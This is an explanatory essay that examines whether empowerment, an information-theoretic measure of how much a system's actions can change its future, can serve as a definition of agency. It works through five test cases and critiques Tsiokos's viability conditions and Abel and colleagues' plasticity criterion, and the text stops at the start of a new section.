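# Can agents be recognised by their power over the future? Empowerment as a definition of agency

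## What empowerment measures and what it would mean to recognise an agent

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. It measures, in bits, how much difference a system's possible actions can make to what happens later. Empowerment is zero if every available action leads to the same result, and one bit if the system can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the idea in 2005.

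An agent, loosely, is something that acts rather than something that is only acted on. People make this distinction routinely but haven't settled on a rule for it. Empowerment is an appealing candidate because it can be computed without knowing what a system wants. A program could take a description of a stone or a person, calculate its empowerment, and use that number to decide whether it is an agent. Whether this would work depends first on what empowerment measures.

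### The loop and the channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, start from a loop of action and observation. The system has a sensor, whose state at time $t$ is $S_t$, and an actuator, such as a motor or a muscle, whose state is $A_t$. A third variable, $R_t$, represents the rest of the system, including the surroundings. At each step $R_t$ determines what the sensor reads, possibly with some noise. The reading influences the next action, and that action and $R_t$ together produce $R_{t+1}$, which the sensor reads next. An action can therefore affect later observations only through its effect on the rest of the system.

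To measure empowerment, we cut the link from sensor to action in this loop. The controller, which normally selects the actions, is left out of the calculation, and the actions can take any value. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the body. The question is then how much of the signal that goes in at the actuator comes out later at the sensor. Engineers ask the same question about a telephone line, and Claude Shannon supplied the tools to answer it in 1948.

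The basic tool is mutual information, which says how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Take a panel with two buttons and a lamp that glows red or green. If someone presses the two buttons equally often and the colour always follows the button, a glance at the lamp settles which button it was, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the colour comes out wrong one time in ten, it drops to 0.53 bits. If the colour is random, it is zero. For any input $X$ and output $Y$ the formula is

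$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the input takes the value $x$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ when the input is $x$. The denominator is the overall probability of $y$, averaged over the inputs.

Mutual information has two defects as a measure of control. It is symmetric, so a barometer's needle and tomorrow's weather carry information about each other even though the needle has no effect on the weather. It also depends on which inputs a person tends to choose. If the person at the panel only ever presses the left button, the mutual information is zero, even though the lamp would have responded perfectly to any button.

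Channel capacity deals with the second defect by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Capacity depends only on the channel $p(y\mid x)$, so the panel has a capacity of 1 bit whatever anyone presses. Reading these probabilities causally fixes the first defect. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) insist on this reading, in which one sets the input from outside and observes what follows. Pushing the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the capacity from needle to weather is zero.

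Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to a later state or observation. In the original definition, for $n$ steps,

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ stands for the sequence of $n$ actions $(A_t, A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+n-1})$, where $n$ is the horizon, and $a_t^n$ stands for one particular sequence. $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor's state just after the last action. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a_t^n)$ on the sequences, and standard iterative algorithms can find it once the channel is known. The sequences are open-loop, meaning each is fixed in advance regardless of what the sensor reads along the way. Since the same actions can have different effects in different places, most applications compute a separate value for each starting state.

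### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information therefore equals the uncertainty about the outcome without knowing the sequence. This uncertainty is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

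In Klyubin and colleagues' example, a walker on an endless square grid has five moves: one cell in any of four directions, or staying put. Its sensor reports its position. In $n$ steps the walker can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. With five steps there are 3,125 sequences of moves but only 61 cells to end in, so empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. The other three thousand sequences don't increase empowerment, because they end in cells the walker can reach anyway.

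If the walker starts in the corner of a large walled room, where a move into a wall leaves it in place, the cells within five steps form a triangle with rows of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 21 cells in total, and $\log_2 21$ is about 4.39 bits. The walker has the same body and the same moves as before, so the loss of about 1.5 bits is due entirely to the walls.

An immovable box on the open grid gets in the walker's way, and five-step empowerment falls as low as 5.86 bits (58 cells). If the walker can push the box, empowerment near it rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the same final position of the walker can now occur with several positions of the box. This increase occurs only if the sensor registers the box. If it doesn't, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the walker can still push the box.

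Empowerment is always measured with respect to some chosen part of the later world, called the output variable. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, illustrates the choice with a book. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives one result if only the visible page counts, and two if the feeling in the hands counts as well. The paper uses the system's sensor as the output variable. Under this definition, a patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, even if a neurosurgeon can see it. The paper also allows a more general version, in which the output can be any function of variables that come causally after the actions. Judging a system from outside will probably require this version.

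### Why random actions give the wrong answer

Empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information over all distributions of actions. Computing the mutual information once, with every action equally likely, would be easier but misleading. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that empowerment leaves out the controller, so there is no default distribution of actions to use, and a uniform one gives redundant actions too much weight.

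Their example is a system with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The system can choose either state, but if it picks actions uniformly at random, the outcome is nearly always the same and the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.08 bits. Capacity is calculated using the distribution over actions that maximises mutual information. Here, that distribution puts half the probability on the last action and spreads the other half over the remaining 99, which gives exactly 1 bit.

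The problem grows with the horizon. A second example from Jung and colleagues has three states, one of them a trap with no exit. From a state in which the two available actions have different outcomes, both methods give 1 bit at a horizon of one step. At five steps, most of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap, so the uniform method gives about 0.2 bits, while capacity is still 1 bit. This matters for detecting agents because most of what a person could do at random over the next hour would be useless or fatal, and a measure that averaged over all of it would assign people very little control.

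### From a drive to a definition

Klyubin and colleagues originally proposed empowerment as a measure of control and a utility function, not as a test for agents. As a utility function, it is a score that a creature or robot can use to decide which situations to prefer. Evolution gives sparse feedback, mostly through death, and they suspected that organisms could use a general guide that works from local information. Their slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all seemed to them special cases of having more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having many available moves is a good sign in itself.

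In one early experiment, an evolutionary search that scored simulated creatures by their empowerment produced different sensors for different places in the same world. The survey by Salge and colleagues lists three hypotheses behind the research programme: that organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment, that evolution increases it, and that maximising it gives artificial systems behaviour useful for many goals. All three presuppose an agent and concern what it does or should do.

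Later work used empowerment to define what an agent *is*. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has non-zero empowerment and non-zero plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, requires that an agent maintain itself within a budget and that the actions available to it within that budget give it positive empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses empowerment as a proxy for how capable an agent is, which again presupposes an agent.

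Using empowerment to define agency is more demanding than using it as a drive. A drive can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual cases, and its designer already knows which parts of the system are motors and which are sensors. A definition has to apply to systems whose motors and sensors nobody has identified.

### What a reliable test would have to do

A test for agents can produce false positives, by calling something an agent when it is not, or false negatives, by missing an agent. A reliable test produces few of either. A condition that every agent meets produces no false negatives, but many things that are not agents may meet it too. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose such a condition in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, and state that it is not sufficient. They also warn against judging by behaviour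 alone, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and the loss is weak evidence about that player's ability.

Counting errors requires an independent idea of the right answers. A widely used one comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which looks for what ordinary and scientific uses of the word "agency" have in common. It gives three conditions and builds adaptive regulation into its final definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents the same material as four conditions, which is more convenient here.

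1. Individuality. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. For Barandiaran and colleagues the system has to draw this boundary itself, as a cell does by building its membrane. A gas has only the shape that its container imposes, and a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it handy to group them.
2. Source of action. The activity comes from the system. A kitten that its mother is warming gets what it needs, but the mother is doing the warming.
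3. Norms. The activity answers to some goal or standard by which it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body and serve no goal of the patient's, so they are not actions. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.
4. Adaptivity. The system adjusts what it does, in the light of what it meets, so as to keep to its norms. A bacterium that swims towards food passes on this and on the other three.

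The second condition seems closest to empowerment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining it through statistical influence, with mutual information as one possible measure, but decided against it because correlations would hardly distinguish someone diving off a cliff from someone falling off it. The two differ physically for a split second, and after that gravity and air determine nearly all of the motion in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues settled instead on the idea that an agent, at certain times, modulates the conditions under which it and its surroundings interact. Empowerment is based on interventions, so it avoids the problem with observed correlations, but it still does not distinguish the diver from the faller if both had the same options at the edge a moment earlier.

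The 2005 formula covers few of the criteria on the full list. Someone has to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment before $A$ and $S$ can be defined. The formula has no term for a goal, and it leaves out the link from sensor to action, so it can't capture adaptivity. A defender of empowerment can reply that the list requires too much and that control over the future is what matters, but then needs another way to decide which verdicts are mistakes.

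Low error rates are not enough if the verdict changes whenever someone redescribes the system. Every calculation needs a frame, which specifies where the system ends, which variables are actions and outputs, and what resolution and horizon to use. Some dependence on the frame is harmless. Going from five steps to six on the open grid raises empowerment from 5.93 to 6.41 bits, but this shouldn't change whether we consider the walker an agent. A more serious case is a small system Tsiokos built that follows a timetable set from outside. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the timetable is labelled as the system's action, but zero if it is treated as part of the surroundings. Abel and colleagues hold that every judgement about agency is relative to a frame, while Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective instead of to the system. It is reasonable to require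 that the verdict stay the same under the changes of description a sensible investigator might make, which is a weaker requirement than complete independence from the frame.

The last requirement is that the quantity can be measured in practice. Capacity depends on what would happen after actions the system may never take, so a recording of the system's behaviour may not be enough to determine its capacity, and experimenting on the system is not always possible.

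### Five test cases

Arguments about agency tend to reuse the same few examples. Abel and colleagues take two of them, a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Five such examples are enough to show how the main views differ.

The rolling stone moves, sometimes fast, and knocks over what it hits. Its path depends on the slope, its own shape and the push that started it.

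A clock also moves, but its own mechanism keeps its hands to a regular schedule whatever is happening in the room. People catch or miss trains depending on the time it shows.

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Its output depends on its input and changes its later input, so it has the complete loop described in the definition. The temperature on its dial also looks like a goal, though somebody else set it.

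A toy car has a motor, steering and a radio receiver. Someone using its remote control could drive it almost anywhere on the floor, but the remote is lying unused in a drawer and the car stands still.

The fifth case is a person, included to catch false negatives because everybody agrees that a person is an agent. Suppose the person is sitting in a chair across the room from the car. Like the car, the person is not moving, but he or she could do many things next.

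## The view that control over the future is enough

One difference between the stone on its hill and the person in the chair is that the person could bring about any of several futures, while the stone could bring about only one. We can describe this difference without mentioning minds. If agency consists only in this power over the future, then positive empowerment should be enough to identify an agent, and goals, beliefs and feelings are extras that some agents have and others lack.

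### The case for control

The usual philosophical senses of "agency" make poor tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agents in a very broad sense are "virtually everywhere", because things that affect each other also act on each other. In this sense, a stone that hits a fence is an agent. More commonly, agency means the capacity to act intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. To apply that theory to a bacterium, we would first have to decide whether bacteria have beliefs. Donald Davidson, whose work the theory builds on, thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

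Control falls between merely causing something and acting on beliefs. A stone that breaks a fence has no alternative to hitting it, so it causes the damage without controlling anything. A bacterium that can either swim straight on or turn has alternatives with different results, whether or not it has beliefs. Himmelreich (2015), in *Agency as difference-making*, defends a related position about moral responsibility. On this account, the link between an agent and an action is causal, and both groups and AI systems may be agents.

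Control also handles a case that is difficult for another simple idea, that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues consider a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, as gravity does for the stone, but the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. It looks much like the stone if we judge by energy, but much more like the person if we judge by the places it could reach.

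Empowerment also has considerable practical advantages. Salge and colleagues point out that even if a creature changed its body completely, one could still calculate its empowerment and compare it with the old value, because the formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes given actions. The calculation doesn't require a list of the creature's goals, or a model of the world beyond the part its actions affect.

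Empowerment also comes in degrees, which fits the intuition that a person is more of an agent than a bacterium. Abel and colleagues observe that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can bring about more outcomes. Friston and Constant (2026) use the measure to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency in a T-shaped maze.

The lowest possible empowerment is zero. A system with only one possible action has zero empowerment at every horizon, however much it moves or changes its surroundings. Its channel has only one input, so no outcome can carry information about which input was used.

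### Tsiokos's definition

Tsiokos has made the most explicit attempt to define an agent using this idea. The birds in the title *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* are six mechanisms, including repair, budgeting and learning, from which Tsiokos thinks lasting objects and their powers emerge. Most of the paper's tests use a small simulated world. The system's actions change a position on a ring, which represents the outside world. The system also has a budget that its actions draw on, a damage bit that noise can flip, a repair action that resets the bit, and a phase that alternates between two values. A system in this world has to meet three conditions to be an agent.

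The first condition is that the system can maintain itself. Tsiokos starts with a list of all the states that count as safe, for example those with some budget left. A program then removes every state from which no action within the budget is certain to lead to another state on the list. Removing these may leave other states without a certain way to stay on the list, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The system meets the condition if this set isn't empty.

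The second condition is that the system keeps stable labels, so that we can keep describing it as the same thing while its hidden details change. Tsiokos measures this with an *idempotence defect*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once, like pressing the call button for a lift. Here the label consists of the position, the budget and the phase, but not the damage bit. For each label, the program runs the system for a fixed number of steps from all the hidden states the label covers, and records the most common label at the end. It then does the same from that new label. The defect is the fraction of labels for which the second run gives a different label from the first.

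Over two steps, the defect was 0 with repair and 1, the worst possible value, without it. Tsiokos concludes that being an object depends on upkeep. But the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of repair, because in the version without repair the system moves right at every step. Position is part of the label, so the label would probably keep changing even if nothing were damaged.

The third condition is positive empowerment over actions within the budget. Tsiokos discards any action sequence that exceeds the budget and calculates the capacity from the remaining sequences to the position on the ring. This restriction is sensible, because a person who can't afford a flight can't choose to be in another country tonight, even if a flight is available.

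### Checks against false control

Two of Tsiokos's tests measure empowerment where there is no control. In one, the system's state changes over time but only one action is available, and empowerment is 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps. This result confirms the arithmetic and shows that empowerment distinguishes changing state from controlling that change, which are often confused.

The other test concerns the timetable error mentioned earlier. A system whose own actions have no effect is wrongly credited with a bit of empowerment because the investigator lists an outside schedule as its action. The calculation is correct with either labelling, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

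Measuring empowerment over several steps can distinguish systems that look equally capable over one step. In one version of the ring world, the effect of moving left or right depends on the phase, so left-then-right can end somewhere different from right-then-left. In the other version, the phase makes no difference. Over one step, both versions have a median empowerment of 1.05 bits. Over two steps, the median is 1.66 bits when order matters and 1.12 bits when it doesn't, and the gap stays about as wide up to five steps.

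Skill also increases empowerment. Tsiokos tested the system at three levels of skill, with moves less likely to slip at each higher level, and median empowerment rose from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then 1.34.

Tsiokos also changed parts of the ring world one at a time and recorded all three quantities, using a horizon of two steps for empowerment:

| Version | Viable states | Median empowerment (bits) | Idempotence defect |
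|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| Order of moves makes no difference | 64 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Costs removed | 64 | 0.79 | 1 |
| No repair, costs kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tsiokos stresses the result in the last row, that without repair no state is viable and there is no agent. But this comparison counts a state as safe if at least one unit of budget is left, damaged or not, so the lack of viable states means that the system can't avoid running out of budget. The zero for empowerment isn't an independent finding, because Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero by convention whenever the viability kernel is empty. The same convention applies in a larger experiment that varied noise and how much budget repair uses, where empowerment and viability disappeared together.

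The last column is stranger, because the system that can't maintain itself has a perfect score for stable labels, and imperfect repair scores better than perfect repair. A system that has run out of money and stopped moving may well keep the same label, but that is hardly what we want from a sign of agency. It is also odd that empowerment drops when costs are removed, since making more sequences affordable can't by itself lower a capacity. Something else must have changed in the dynamics or in the states included in the median.

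Tsiokos uses these small designed worlds to illustrate definitions, and doesn't claim that they capture the richness of real organisms, that agents need goals or consciousness, or that empowerment is the final measure of agency. A system could have high empowerment and be aimless, or pursue one goal relentlessly with very little empowerment. Tsiokos also takes the list of possible actions as given, but working out that list is a large part of the job for a program meant to find agents by itself.

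### What positive empowerment says about the five cases

Suppose we drop the extra conditions and call anything with positive empowerment an agent. To judge this from outside the system, we can use whatever the system might affect as the output variable. For the thermostat, this is the room's temperature, and for the car, it is the position on the floor.

The stone has no actuator and therefore nothing to vary. Its empowerment is zero, and the test correctly rejects it.

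The clock also has zero empowerment, unless an investigator makes the timetable error by counting the displayed hour as the clock's action. If the investigator then recorded which of twelve hourly trains people caught, they could credit the clock with up to $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits.

The causal reading of channel capacity dealt with the barometer, but it doesn't prevent this error, which is to credit the clock with a choice it doesn't have. The clock's hands do affect what people do, since someone who moved them forward would make people early for their trains.

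But the thermostat is in much the same position, since the temperature and the dial setting determine what its switch does at any moment. It passes because the calculation ignores the controller and lets the switch take either value. If an hour of heating makes a detectable difference to the room, empowerment is 1 bit. If the heating can go on or off every ten minutes and only the total heating time matters, the hour has seven possible outcomes and empowerment is 2.81 bits. To avoid the timetable error, Tsiokos requires that an action be genuinely controllable, and a strict reader could use that rule to fail the thermostat along with the clock. Empowerment alone can't settle whether the thermostat should pass, because its value depends on which variables the investigator lists as actions.

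The toy car passes this test easily. If it moves over the floor as the walker moved over its grid, it also scores 5.93 bits over five steps, because the score doesn't depend on who or what chooses the moves. A flat battery would reduce the car's score to zero, but taking the remote out of the drawer wouldn't change it.

This car would fail under the original formula, because Klyubin and colleagues measure effects at the system's own sensor, and no movement of the car changes what its radio receiver picks up while the remote is off. This does little to save the view, because the car passes if someone fits a camera to it and uses the picture as the sensor reading, even though nobody is driving it.

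The person also passes, as any reasonable test requires. Three of the five verdicts match what most people would expect, the thermostat is open to dispute, and the idle car looks like a clear false positive. A defender could accept the car as an agent of a low degree, but on these figures it would rank above the thermostat, even though only the thermostat is doing anything.

### Whether the extra conditions exclude the car

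Tsiokos's full definition is more demanding, but whether it excludes the car depends on what counts as safe. If being safe only means being in one piece, the car can stay safe for years by standing still. So can the stone, which fails the definition only because it lacks empowerment. If safety also requires a charged battery, a car that can't recharge itself fails, because its battery will run down whatever commands it receives.

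If there is a charging dock that the car could drive to, the car passes again, even if it never moves. A state is viable if some feasible choice of actions would keep the system safe, whether or not anything will make that choice. Viability, like empowerment, depends on what the system could do, so it can't make up for the absence of a driver. Stable labels don't help either, because an object that stands still keeps its labels.

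Taken literally, the viability condition also excludes the person. It requires every possible outcome of an action, however unlikely, to be safe. A person has some small chance of dying in the next hour whatever they do, so no state guarantees survival and the kernel is empty. Tsiokos acknowledges that the requirement is strict and that other uses may call for versions that tolerate some risk. A version that required only a high chance of remaining intact until tomorrow would include the person, but it would also include the car without its dock, as long as the battery was full.

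### Whether adding conditions gives up the original claim

Tsiokos separates agency from what the paper calls "agenthood" to argue that the extra conditions are not an admission that control isn't enough. Agenthood is existing as a lasting thing with actions of its own, and agency is the difference those actions make. Control can then be the whole of agency, while the other conditions establish that something exists to exercise it. This is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to identify agents, because they have to check for agenthood as well.

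A bolder reply is that self-maintenance is already part of control. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that a system whose empowerment falls to zero can't recover by its own efforts. A robot that has been switched off has zero empowerment, even if it has plenty of energy left, because it can do nothing to regain control. A system that keeps its empowerment above zero therefore preserves its ability to go on doing so, which they liken to the way a living thing maintains its own organisation. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the weaker claim that systems with more empowerment tend to be better able to stay intact.

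Neither argument makes the extra conditions redundant. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself give a system an existence it must work to preserve. Most robots don't have to repair themselves to keep existing, and neither does the car. In Tsiokos's table, empowerment falls by a third when the order of moves stops mattering, while the number of viable states stays at 64. Because empowerment can change this much while viability stays the same, it is a poor substitute for measuring viability directly.

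Even with its additions, the definition covers only part of what Barandiaran and colleagues require, and they hold that all three of their conditions are necessary. They illustrate individuality with a clock, whose parts are physically linked, but what belongs to the clock *as a clock* depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Stable labels don't answer this objection, because a label chosen by an observer can also be stable.

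The idle car is a more basic problem, because it can meet all three of Tsiokos's conditions even though nothing is selecting its actions. More control or better upkeep would still leave nothing selecting them. Abel and colleagues add a directly relevant condition, plasticity, which requires a system's observations to influence what it does.

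## The view that an agent must also be open to influence

A toy car with nobody driving it could go almost anywhere on the floor, but nothing that happens in the room affects what it does. Under a criterion that Abel and colleagues speculate about, an agent needs influence in both directions. A system with inputs and outputs qualifies if and only if its empowerment and its plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions, are both above zero. In a less technical account of the work, they describe a system that can't adapt as just "pushing", and one that can't steer as just absorbing.

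They use the word "speculate" both times they state this criterion, and they leave a full conceptual analysis for later. According to Hadi (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Abel told a seminar that the two quantities give only a partial account of agency. Most of the work consists of definitions and theorems, which could be correct even if the criterion is wrong.

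### Counting information in one direction

The original formula for empowerment uses the mutual information between actions and a later sensor reading. This works because the actions are open-loop, meaning they don't depend on observations. If they can, mutual information no longer separates a system's influence on the world from the world's influence on the system.

Suppose a machine outputs "heads" or "tails" at each step, and then someone tosses a coin. The machine's first output is always "heads", and each later output repeats the previous toss. The machine has no effect on the coin, but over ten steps its outputs and the tosses share 9 bits of mutual information, because the last nine outputs copy the first nine tosses.

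Directed information counts the flow in one direction only. James Massey defined it in 1990, building on Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication from 1973. For two sequences $X_{1:n}=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ and $Y_{1:n}=(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$, it is

$$I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". To calculate it, we go through the $Y$ sequence one step at a time. At step $i$ we already know all the earlier values of $Y$, and we ask how uncertain $Y_i$ still is. Then we look at the values of $X$ up to that point. The amount by which they reduce the uncertainty is that step's contribution, and the directed information is the total.

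In the coin example, the directed information from outputs to tosses is zero, because the machine's outputs don't help anyone predict the next toss. The directed information from tosses to outputs is 9 bits, because each of the last nine outputs is unpredictable from the earlier outputs but certain once we have seen the tosses.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to define empowerment for closed-loop controllers, which can respond to what they observe along the way:

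$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})$$

Here $A$ stands for actions, $O$ for observations, $\lambda$ for a controller and $\Lambda$ for the set of controllers under consideration. This version includes every observation along the way, whereas the original included only the last. For the walker on the open grid, this change raises five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.61, because each of the 3,125 possible sequences of moves produces a different record of positions.

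Capdepuy gives an example in which control depends entirely on seeing the state of the world. An electronic gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The system sets one input, and the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the system can see the other input, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it can't, its empowerment is zero, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the system chooses.

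### From directed information to plasticity

Directed information covers two sequences of equal length that both start at the first step. Abel and colleagues wanted to ask more flexible questions, such as how much this morning's observations influence this afternoon's actions. Their generalised directed information allows any window from $a$ to $b$ for one sequence and any window from $c$ to $d$ for the other:

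$$I(X_{a:b}\to Y_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(X_{a:m_i};Y_i\mid K_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the smaller of $b$ and $i$, so each step uses only the part of the $X$ window that has already happened. $K_i$ is everything already known at step $i$. As before, this includes all the earlier values of $Y$, but it now also includes everything in $X$ before its window. Otherwise earlier events could create the appearance of influence. For example, if $X_1$ fixed both $X_3$ and $Y_4$, then $X_3$ might seem to affect $Y_4$ when it doesn't. The result is always zero if the $X$ window begins after the $Y$ window has ended.

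Plasticity is this quantity measured from observations to actions, $I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})$, and empowerment is the same quantity measured from actions to observations. For a given controller in a given environment, both measure realised influence, the information that actually flows. Maximising empowerment over controllers, or plasticity over environments, gives potential influence.

Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is above zero exactly when, at some step, knowing the past leaves uncertainty about an action and the observations in the window reduce that uncertainty. A system has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, if it acts completely at random, or if its actions depend only on elapsed time or on its own earlier actions. In an experiment Hadi describes, a learning program chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Its plasticity fell as its choices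 became more random, and reached zero when they were completely random.

### The mirror and the limit

The two directions of influence add up to the total. In 2005 Massey and P. C. Massey proved a conservation law:

$$I(X_{1:n};Y_{1:n})=I(X_{1:n}\to Y_{1:n})+I(Y_{1:n}\hookrightarrow X_{1:n})$$

The hooked arrow marks a small adjustment to account for $X$ going first at each step, which means that only earlier values of $Y$ can influence it. In the coin example, the 9 bits of mutual information divide into 0 bits from machine to coin and 9 bits from coin to machine. Abel and colleagues extend the law to arbitrary windows.

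They also point out that a controller and an environment are the same kind of mathematical object. Each takes the history so far and gives probabilities for what comes next, which is an action for a controller and an observation for an environment. If we swap the labels "action" and "observation", each becomes the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

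In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, for example, each player is the other's environment. Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on him is both her empowerment and his plasticity. If Alice has more chips, she can place a wider range of bets, which increases her empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to.

The conservation law limits how large the two quantities can be together. Their sum is a mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty in either sequence. If the windows contain $k$ observations and $l$ actions, then

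$$\mathfrak{E}+\mathfrak{P}\le\min\{k\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\;l\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where $\mathfrak{P}$ is plasticity, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. For the machine and the coin, the limit over ten steps is 10 bits, and plasticity already takes up 9 of them. A system well below the limit can increase both quantities at once. The limit also applies only when both are measured over the same pair of windows, so a system can alternate between learning and controlling.

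To show the trade-off, Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever is more effective in each successive room, until in the last the mouse has full control of the light. The mouse gets the most new information from the light in the first room and the least in the last.

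Under the proposed definition of agency, a system whose empowerment reached the upper limit would have zero plasticity, so it wouldn't be an agent. We might accept this for a machine that ignores everything around it, but less easily for someone who is merely very good at getting the results they want.

### What the second condition excludes

The second condition clearly rules out the clock. Its hands depend only on how much time has passed, so its plasticity is zero. An investigator who makes the timetable error can still credit the clock with 3.58 bits of empowerment, but it no longer counts as an agent, even if nobody notices the mistake.

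The idle car also fails this test. Its observations have no influence on its actions, because its wheels don't move whatever happens in the room. The stone still fails, because it has no actions to influence. The person passes, and so does the thermostat, if we set aside whether a controller that follows a fixed rule has any realised empowerment.

The result for the car depends on using realised plasticity. The car has a working radio receiver, so in an environment where someone used the remote, radio signals would move its wheels. If we take the maximum over a set of environments that includes this one, the car's plasticity is positive, as is its potential empowerment. Abel and colleagues define both versions of each quantity but don't specify which their criterion uses. The result for the clock doesn't depend on this choice if its surroundings never affect its mechanism, because its plasticity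 is then zero in every environment.

### A chess player with no plasticity

Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where the same history always leads to the same observation. Suppose the person in our fifth case plays chess against a program that always gives the same reply to the same sequence of moves. The person studies each reply before moving, but has zero plasticity for the whole game. Anyone who knew the person's moves so far could work out all the program's replies, so learning the replies wouldn't help them predict the person's next move.

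The walker on the grid has the same problem. Its world is deterministic, so if it starts from a known cell, no controller could make it an agent, despite its 5.93 bits of empowerment.

One of Abel and colleagues' replies is that a deterministic environment couldn't have turned out differently, so it gives the agent no alternatives to respond to. This is hard to accept in the case of the chess player, who would have moved differently if the opponent had.

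They also suggest thinking of plasticity in terms of interventions, in which an experimenter changes the environment and watches how the system responds. Plasticity is then the maximum over all the environments the experimenter can create. If these are all deterministic, plasticity is zero in each one, so the maximum is zero too. The experimenter has to introduce some randomness, for example by secretly tossing a coin to decide which of two chess programs will reply. The player then passes, because the replies carry information that the player's own moves don't. But this result relies on potential plasticity, and if the experimenter can also use the remote control, the idle car passes too.

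Their other reply is to measure the influence of observations on something inside the system, such as its memory, instead of on its actions. A player who remembers only the last five observations can't reconstruct the whole game, so even a deterministic opponent may seem unpredictable. This version probably describes the chess player better, but it gives up the advantage of judging a system only by its inputs and outputs. It also counts recording devices as plastic. The idle car would qualify without ever moving if it had a camera that saved its pictures, because its memory would then change with what it observed.

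A stricter version measures how much observations influence the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This would exclude the recording car, because saving pictures doesn't change how it acts. It would also exclude the thermostat, which responds to the temperature but never changes its rule. But it would exclude any organism with a fixed set of responses too, however well those responses kept it alive.

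A system that fails the criterion may also pass if a different time window is chosen. Hadi reports that Abel used language models as an example. Within one conversation, a model's output depends heavily on the text it has received. Over weeks or months without any update to the model, its plasticity would be zero. The criterion doesn't specify which windows matter. If an agent must have plasticity over every window, a person in a deep sleep fails. If any window will do, one brief response can be enough for a system to qualify.

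### Systems that pass too easily

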